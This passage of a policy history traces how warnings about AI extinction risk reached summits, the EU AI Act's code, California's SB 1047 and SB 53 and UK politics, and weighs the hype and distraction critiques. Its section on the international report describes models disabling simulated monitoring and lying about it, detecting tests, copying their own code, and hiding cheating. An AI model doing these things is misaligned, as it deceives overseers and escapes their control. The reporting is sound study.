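A separate agreement on testing involved fewer governments. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants were ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China was not among them. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the deal a "landmark agreement" to test models before release. The companies joined voluntarily, so any of them could later withdraw. Sunak closed the summit by quoting Stephen Hawking, whose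 name still carried authority five years after his death.

The diplomats' phrase about issues of control got further than the wording of the extinction statement. It reappears in a recital of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, in a list of dangers that "international approaches" had identified. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how officials and judges read the articles that are. Particular words can rarely be traced from a summit into a statute in this subject, as they can here. None of the wording in the earlier texts from 2016 to 2018 had reached a statute.

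### Yoshua Bengio takes office

At the end of the summit, Sunak announced that Bengio, whom he introduced as a Turing Prize winner and a "godfather of AI", would chair an international report on the science of AI. Bengio had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement that year. His prize had made him a newsworthy signatory, and it now helped qualify him to summarise the evidence for governments.

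*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the current edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. Governments, by contrast, approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The report makes no policy recommendations. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it, and Britain's AI institute provides part of the secretariat.

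Not everyone Bengio brought into the project shares his fears. The senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned the urgency of the extinction statement, and Thomas Dietterich, who had objected to surveys that ask researchers for a probability of doom. Nick Jennings, also a senior adviser, told British MPs in 2016 that AI of the kind seen in films was a very long way off.

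Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as deceiving their overseers and carrying out long plans, and a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully. People would also have to deploy them with enough access to do damage.

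For each capability, the writers describe what researchers had seen by the end of 2025. In a laboratory, models that had to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. Models had begun to recognise when someone was testing them, which makes the tests less trustworthy. At least one model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not work alone for long enough to carry out a takeover. The writers conclude that systems showed early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control.

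Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about extinction, and they trace the dispute to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some experts find extinction plausible. Others reply that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues give no probability and do not say how many experts are on each side. A minister who wants to know whether to worry learns that the likelihood is unusually ambiguous and that preparation may take a long time, which is an honest answer but leaves almost any policy open.

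Part of the assessment soon went out of date. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026) described recent cases in which companies' AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. Yet a review from the following month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), still rated the evidence for loss-of-control scenarios as weak. The review scored studies on whether they measured the intended property, covered all of it, and applied outside the laboratory. It warned that the low rating reflected immature tests and was not a finding that the risk was low.

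The international report also narrowed in scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves these out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It refers readers who want the broader picture to a new United Nations scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the panel published preliminary findings in July 2026, he said that science could not yet rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable AI, whether from systems acting alone or from malicious use, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His warning is more pointed than anything in the report he chairs for governments, which includes other people's doubts alongside his own.

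Bengio's most consequential post was in Brussels. The AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", but describes them only broadly, so the European Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice explaining how to meet them. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that Bengio would lead the group on technical risk mitigation, and again mentioned the Turing Award. The Commission said it had selected the chairs after an open call. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing and the leaders' international expertise.

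AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) records that the code's safety and security chapter came out in July 2025 under the names of three chairs, Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, and six vice-chairs. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the final text identifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and "loss of human control over AI". Early drafts had also listed violations of fundamental rights.

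Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties are mandatory and applied from August 2025. The Commission could enforce them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In practice, a large AI company that sells in Europe has to assess whether people could lose control of its model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code's safety chapter might shape expectations well beyond Europe.

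Bengio's part in that result is hard to measure. Hill counts nearly 1,000 participants in the drafting, and the Commission had its own reasons for including the risk. In a press release that ASIS International quotes, the Commission named "loss of control over the model" alongside chemical and biological weapons and threats to fundamental rights. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites von der Leyen's quotation and Bengio's appointment as signs that a speculative story is "materializing in policy decisions". The same few people do appear at several points, but the appointment alone doesn't show that Bengio changed the law. Comparing successive drafts of the code with the participants' submissions would be a better test.

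### Scientists on both sides in California

Eminent scientists disagreed in public about California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

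Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and called it the bare minimum in a letter they wrote with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also supported it. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image collection had made the neural-network breakthrough of 2012 possible. Li argued that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models, discourage them from sharing code, and so hurt universities and small firms. She also objected that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

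Each camp could question the other's motives. Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that might have sold safety services, and he gave up his stake after critics noticed.

Signing the extinction statement in May 2023 was evidently a poor guide to whether a signatory's company would accept a law sixteen months later. Altman and Hassabis had both signed, but OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

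The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. A small specialised model might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". These are reasonable criticisms of the drafting, and he could make them without choosing between Hinton and Li. He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which suggests he may also have been considering the bill's effect on the state's industry.

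Newsom then asked Li and two other academics to advise him on what to do instead. Here too, prestige led to a government role, this time for an opponent of the bill. The group recommended openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

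| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
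| Penalties | Linked to the cost of training the model | Up to $1 million for each violation |

SB 53 therefore kept the provisions that produce information and dropped the most demanding restraints on developers. A $1 million fine means little to a company worth hundreds of billions, but the law does carry penalties, and it explicitly addresses loss of control. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, including through a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Politicians had talked about extinction in their speeches, but to write a law that a court could apply, they had to set a much lower threshold.

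### Paris and Westminster

The summits after Bletchley soon changed their emphasis. In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, where President Macron announced investments. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and he warned European governments against excessive regulation. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain said this was partly because the declaration did not address national security enough.

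Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It continued its research on loss of control. The turn away from "safety" therefore set back the study of present harms at least as much as the study of catastrophe, although the people who feared catastrophe were no longer central to the summits.

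Bareis and colleagues name Vance among the politicians and investors whose ties helped move the extinction agenda "into the center of US policymaking". His speech in Paris fits that claim very badly. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and the administration's main complaint about AI rules was that there were too many.

Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models but did not produce a bill. In December 2025 more than 100 members from both houses of Parliament called on it to keep the promise. ControlAI, a campaign group whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, organised the call, which opens by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who regard the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* has since put the number of supporters at over 125, which is fewer than a tenth of all members, and the regulation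 they called for has yet to become law.

The names include Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the Lords committee that concluded in 2018 that many hopes and fears about AI were out of touch with reality. Either Clement-Jones had changed his mind or AI had changed enough to make the fear seem more realistic to him.

ControlAI attributes the support partly to thousands of messages from the public, and reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. It also says that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI. Steady lobbying may have won as much support as the famous names, though the lobbyists opened their case with those names.

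### Why governments listened

The simplest rival explanation is visible progress in AI. In 2016 the White House had set extinction aside because general AI seemed to be decades away. By the spring of 2023 officials could hold a conversation with GPT-4, and that estimate no longer seemed reliable. Britain announced its £100 million about six weeks after GPT-4's release and more than a month before the extinction statement. But progress alone can't explain why politicians spoke of extinction in particular. Chatbots also made job losses and fake news more plausible, and a government responding only to the technology could have held a summit on those instead.

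Companies had better access to ministers than anyone else. The heads of three laboratories discussed existential threats in Downing Street before the extinction statement came out, and the government's announcement of the summit included praise from two of them. Their influence would help to explain why Britain chose voluntary testing. It explains the binding measures much less well, since the largest companies fought SB 1047, and TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the AI Act while its chief executive toured the world asking for regulation. Companies seem to have welcomed official concern about extinction as long as it did not lead to rules that constrained them.

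The third explanation is money from philanthropists. In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had paid for much of the work on AI safety, was also funding AI advisers in Congress, federal departments and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed these advisers, and some worked for legislators who were drafting AI policy. Critics told Bordelon that the network was steering Washington towards remote dangers and licences that would suit the leading companies. A month earlier Politico had described similar connections around Sunak's taskforce.

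Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Horizon denied that it existed to promote particular policies. Neither reply rules out influence, because a donor can affect what a programme's graduates are likely to care about without picking each participant. The arrangement was also less unusual than it sounded. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other technology companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress through a long-established scientific association.

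The timing suggests that the donors' money could supply expertise but could not by itself make legislators take up extinction risk. Horizon began in 2022, and the donors had been paying for research and training for years before that, but most legislators took notice only in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT and the warnings. By then the donors had trained people who could write a briefing or a draft bill at short notice, which an office with no technical staff would have found very useful. Yet the licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley produced under these conditions made no progress.

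The effect of prestige is easiest to see in officials' language. Von der Leyen and Sunak quoted the signatories, the summit's press release cited them, and Bengio's title came up nearly every time he got a new post. Measures that would not have existed without the signatories are much harder to find. The EU had proposed its law two years earlier, and Britain had already funded its taskforce. The strongest candidates are narrower: the summit's focus on the most capable models, the report that Bengio chairs, and the few lines about loss of control in the AI Act and its code.

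## The charges of hype and distraction, and how they have been tested

Critics gave a less flattering explanation for why ministers so readily quoted the extinction warnings. The hype charge is that the warnings exaggerate AI's power and so serve the companies that sell it. The distraction charge is that focusing on extinction takes attention, money or regulation away from the harm AI already does. Many critics make both charges at once, but each needs its own evidence, because whether a warning is exaggerated doesn't determine whether it crowds out other subjects.

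### The case that the warnings are hype

Margaret Mitchell, who had written the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, quickly criticized the pause letter of March 2023. She told Reuters that its writers had taken "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and that their narrative benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

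That June, Nature's editors took up the complaint in *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop AI, which encourages investment and weakens the arguments for regulating the industry. They also thought this image let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

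Bender made the argument at greater length with Alex Hanna, the research director of Gebru's new institute, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. In their view, ChatGPT produces fluent text without understanding or reasoning, like an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the toy that answers questions with stock phrases. They argue that too much of the research suggesting otherwise comes from companies or industry-funded academics, and that outsiders can't check it. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data but gave nobody access to the data. They say that people who fear extinction then cite this research, which leads regulators to focus on imaginary scenarios. Meanwhile, they argue, the companies are held only to "toothless voluntary commitments", even though their products already contribute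 to discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

Critics were still making the charge in 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The cigarette makers answered the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, flood the public with potential future risks. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) looks at system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's training and failures. One OpenAI card included a frightening anecdote about GPT-4 but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. Companies publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that the scary parts may be the best advertising there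 is.

### A company's interest and the truth of its claim

Bender and Hanna's premise about what AI can do has held up least well. Later models have solved many problems that could not have been in their training data, and in 2026 one escaped its test environment. In May 2026, Bender still spoke of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). A particular company's claim may well be unsubstantiated, but the general argument that language models are too weak to be dangerous no longer holds.

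The premise about secrecy has held up much better. If a company withholds its data, outsiders have to rely on its claims about what its model can do. The GPT-4 anecdote shows how a true story can mislead when the prompts are missing. But withholding data can lead outsiders to underestimate a danger as easily as to overestimate it.

Critics disagree about how companies profit from the warnings. Nature's editors thought that extinction talk helps firms avoid regulation. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* argues nearly the opposite, that frightened governments will introduce licences that protect Google, OpenAI and Microsoft from small competitors. A company might want both, through rules that burden its rivals and spare itself. But then the charge fits almost anything a company does, so its lobbying is better evidence. Sam Altman suggested licences in 2023. The next year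 OpenAI and Google opposed California's SB 1047, although it would not have affected most small firms. The companies seem more inclined to tolerate alarming talk while resisting binding rules than to use regulation to eliminate rivals.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that industry leaders who thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. That is a fair challenge to anyone who expects disaster from the next model. It is weaker against someone who puts the risk at a few per cent over several decades and believes that competitors would carry on regardless, although an executive who only wanted to make money would make the same argument.

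Even if a company gains from warning about extinction, its interest is not evidence that the danger is unreal. Companies can profit from warning about a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do, or from denying one, as cigarette makers did. If Altman would have issued the same warning whether or not he believed it, his warning is not evidence either way, and we should judge the danger as though he had kept quiet. I. J. Good wrote about a machine that people might fail to control half a century before OpenAI existed, and professors such as Stuart Russell have made the case without an AI company to promote.

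Suspicion has also made it hard for AI companies to say anything credible. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when they promise to transform people's lives, many people find little in their own experience to justify the excitement, and when they warn of vast power, people ask why they are racing to build it. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the criticism of his company's messaging and wrote that the fairer complaint was that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. Anthropic's share sale of November 2026 also raises the question of self-interest.

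### The case for distraction

Two weeks after Geoffrey Hinton announced he had left Google, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), warned against "sci-fi" "dressed up as science" and asked people to focus on today's problems. Many others said much the same that summer, usually without explaining how concern about one danger would reduce concern about another.

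Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain the distraction charge in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, funders have limited budgets, and academics can't think about every risk at once. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so they tend to focus on the same thing. Calling extinction a global priority therefore puts it ahead of something else, such as surveillance, the effects of AI on workers, or climate change. Richards and colleagues compare extinction from AI with an asteroid strike, which is possible and would be terrible, but which they think governments are right to spend little on.

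Richards and colleagues add that rules written for a superintelligence may interfere with other rules. For example, a ban on publishing the most capable models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it would also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They still want some research on extinction to continue, and they admit that the subject gets policymakers interested in safety. They object only to ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

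One of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also complained about speculative predictions. Companies evidently had people on both sides, and a firm facing new rules on powerful models has an interest in calling extinction risk a distraction. By the reasoning above, that interest doesn't count against the distraction argument either.

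In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues fear that people will give the risk of extinction too much weight because it makes such good headlines. They begin with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and a stampede of larger animals soon joins it in running towards the sea. *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a shorter piece for the BMJ group, objects that catastrophe "sells too well".

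Jecker and colleagues also argue that if extinction risk justifies halting AI, it must justify much more action on nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which seem at least as likely to become existential. They add that halting AI would mean losing benefits, since AI has already helped researchers find two new antibiotics. To show that scientists worry more about the present, they cite a 2023 Nature poll of 1,600 researchers, 58% of whom said that AI tools can entrench bias. But that poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is poor evidence of what the respondents thought about extinction. Jecker and colleagues conclude only that people should take extinction risk seriously, alongside other urgent concerns.

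### The assumptions in the academic papers

How much attention AI extinction risk deserves depends partly on how good the arguments for it are. Bareis and colleagues tried to judge those arguments from the peer-reviewed literature. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 papers on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that were only loosely related, they had 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

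Bareis and colleagues were critical of the papers. Many defined AI by comparing it with people, as though the two were rivals. A considerable number assumed that AI would become conscious or sentient, without explaining how. Estimates of dates and probabilities were very common, and Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make a guess look like a measurement and turn its author into an "expert". Almost none of the papers discussed what a runaway AI would depend on, such as chips, electricity, investment and the decisions of the companies that own the machines.

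The criticism of the numbers is strong, since surveys of AI researchers have produced very different answers after small changes in wording. The criticism about sentience misses the usual argument for extinction risk, which requires a machine that plans well and resists correction, but not one that has feelings. The sample explains some of this mismatch. It includes a paper that applies the thought of the theologian Romano Guardini to evil machines, but the databases leave out preprints and forum posts, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed some views, but conclude that these futures are speculative worries that policymakers need not prioritise. They found that many papers argue badly, which does not show that the papers' conclusions are false.

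### How unlikely a disaster has to be before people can ignore it

Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre, and the historian Matthew Connelly answered Nature's editors within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. Price (2023) then developed the reply alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which defends the principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors follow this principle when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts instead risk acquitting guilty people, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

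Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster seals warned that the seals could fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had said they were aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a rough comparison with commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He thinks any risk to the whole species above that level is too high.

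The burden of proof therefore falls on people who want to dismiss the danger. Nature's editors wrote of "fearmongering narratives". Price replied that they could not possibly have the expertise to dismiss scientists like Russell with the certainty that so large a risk demands, and called their attitude "little short of reckless". He also noted that people often attack the motives of those who give unwelcome warnings.

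Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning shows where the principle is strong and where it is weak. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss, *r* the share of the risk that a precaution removes, and *C* the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose that a safety rule removes a tenth of the risk to 8 billion people, and that its downsides are as bad as losing 8,000 lives. The rule is worth having if the probability of extinction is above one in 100,000. A larger loss lowers this threshold, as Price says. But a small *r* raises it again, and if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, *r* may be close to zero. Richards and colleagues make this point when they write that guessing how a superintelligence might manipulate people does not produce a concrete rule that a regulator could adopt.

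Their better-known objection is that the argument resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal reasoned that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes belief in God the sensible bet. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero, which leaves nothing to debate. Philosophers discuss a related puzzle, "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing it over.

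Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about tiny probabilities, and says that we then have to rely on expert judgement. But he denies that it applies here, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He doesn't need to assume an infinite loss either, since the loss of 8 billion lives is enough. This is a good answer even if the experts' estimates are inaccurate. Half of the researchers that Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5% or more. If that figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be one in 20,000, well above the airline standard.

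Price's principle therefore refutes the view that extinction risk is too speculative to discuss, but it does much less to show what should take priority. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war also meet its low threshold, and it does not rank them. Price wanted people to work on present and long-term risks together and called the polarisation between the two camps a distraction. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction.

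### Taking the popular objections apart

The critics had mostly written in newspapers and magazines. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three of the critics' arguments as premises and conclusions so that philosophers can test them. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute.

They break the distraction argument into two premises: talk of extinction has four effects, and those effects draw attention away from present harms. They answer each effect with evidence:

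| Alleged effect of extinction talk | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate the policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Executives did so in tobacco and energy too, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Google's chief executive publicly criticised biased images from its Gemini model; OpenAI allegedly used contracts to stop staff reporting safety risks |
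| Politicians write laws about future AI | Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content |

Some of these replies are stronger than others. ChatGPT surely explains most of the investment. The Gemini case proves little, because Google was reacting to a scandal it could not ignore, and a company might still prefer to talk about the distant future when it has the choice. California is only one example, though a telling one. Swoboda and colleagues admit that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer who spends a month removing racist text from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

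Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the argument from human frailty. It holds that AI is dangerous only when people are careless, foolish or malicious, so society should deal with those failings and need not study superintelligence. They reply that several research teams might each behave responsibly and still produce something dangerous together. If a defender answers that failing to coordinate is also a frailty, then every accident counts as frailty, and the advice amounts to telling people not to make mistakes. Finding out which mistakes matter most would still require studying the disaster scenarios.

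The last argument is that humanity would have many chances to stop before AI could do without people. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for its power stations, chips and cables, so it would have good reason to keep them alive until the entire economy ran without them. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the point more briefly when he advised against building a doomsday computer.

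Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints are unreliable once a superintelligence exists, because a system better than people at planning and persuasion could convince them to let it past. This reply only works for readers who accept that such a system is possible. Earlier checkpoints, such as the one the pause letter was an attempt to use, are more promising, and the two sides disagree about them less than it seems.

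### Three experiments with headlines

Before Hoes and Gilardi (2025), nobody had properly tested whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

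Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One set was about AI as a threat to human existence, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone or politics.

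In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Because this "capability" question might mix up probability and severity, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately in the second experiment how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table gives the average change among people who had read the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks changes that remain statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

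| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.25* (1–5 scale), +0.31 (1–10 scale) |
| Capability to cause present harm | +0.18* (1–5 scale) | – | +0.12 (1–5 scale), +0.14 (1–10 scale) |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably make them less worried about present harms. In every group of the June experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

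One result supports the distraction argument. In the May experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, though, and with that many, a few will look significant by luck. After correction for multiple tests, the result just missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.051, against 0.05). There was no drop in the June experiment, which was larger and had participants rate every statement rather than one of each type. The May result was therefore probably a fluke, but the June experiment included no Britons, so an effect in Britain remains possible.

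Some readers on the other side overstated the results. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* described them as clear evidence that extinction stories increase concern about present harms. After correction, only the February figure supports this. A commenter also noted that the finding covers only the effect of extinction stories, and that talk of present harms might still reduce concern about extinction.

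The experiments have more basic limits. Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, which is a weak substitute for months of news coverage. More importantly, ratings require no trade-offs. Someone can give extinction and bias nine out of ten each, but a legislature that spends a day on one bill can't spend the same day on another. Richards and colleagues had based their argument on this kind of scarcity. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple, individual-level version of the distraction argument and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

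### Legislators, funders and editors

Early evidence mostly suggests that the extinction warnings did not distract institutions from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as catastrophe. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches for AI ethics grew or held steady after the warnings, and that funding continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to Gebru's institute. Both grants were larger than the foundation's earlier grants to them. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

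The search data are the weakest part. The analysis tried to control for general interest in AI, which drives searches for both extinction and the other topics. For most topics, the estimated effect of interest in extinction was indistinguishable from zero. It was slightly negative for copyright and slightly positive for the Algorithmic Justice League. These estimates hold only if nothing else affected both kinds of search.

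All these figures also come from a year in which AI was booming, so work on bias could have received more money than before but less than it would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so the August payments may reflect opinions formed before the warnings.

Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned the urgency of the extinction statement in 2023, changed his mind about the charge of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a comment in which he distinguished individual opinions from the coalitions that influence policy, and said the distraction argument had failed for both. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were unwilling to work together. He reached this view more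 than a year before Hoes and Gilardi published.

Editors do not seem to have dropped present harms either. Up to October 2024, bias and discrimination appeared in nearly twice as many articles about AI's harms as existential risk did. Experts also worry about a range of risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation.

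Some later evidence, however, supports the charge of distraction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms. Several official bodies have narrowed their focus in this way. At Bletchley Park, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one dealt with society more broadly. Later, Britain's AI institute, the EU's code and the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs all dropped bias or fundamental rights but kept loss of control.

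Fear of extinction may not have caused these changes. Britain was turning to crime and national security, the EU's AI Act protects fundamental rights in other provisions, and Bengio's report left the broader subjects to a United Nations panel. The organisers at Bletchley said that existing international processes were better suited to present harms. That may be true, but leaving a subject to another process can also push it off the agenda. Legislators can resist this, however. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers. Critics' repeated warnings about distraction may have helped to prevent it.

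### Which versions survive

The hype charge is justified against particular companies and documents. OpenAI published a frightening anecdote without the facts that made it less frightening, and executives who signed the extinction statement opposed a law meant to prevent catastrophes. These are good reasons to give an executive's warning little weight unless outsiders can check the evidence behind it. But the charge does not explain where the extinction risk claim came from, and it cannot disprove it.

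The distraction argument is wrong about how brief exposure to extinction headlines affects ordinary readers, at least in the United States. It remains unproven for whole governments and for philanthropy, where most of the evidence so far is against it. It is most plausible for a single organization with a fixed staff, or a report with a fixed length, when the people in charge decide that safety means preventing catastrophe. Researchers could test that version by comparing successive drafts, agendas and budgets, and by asking the people who made the cuts why they made them.

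## 2025–2026: company employees and wider coalitions

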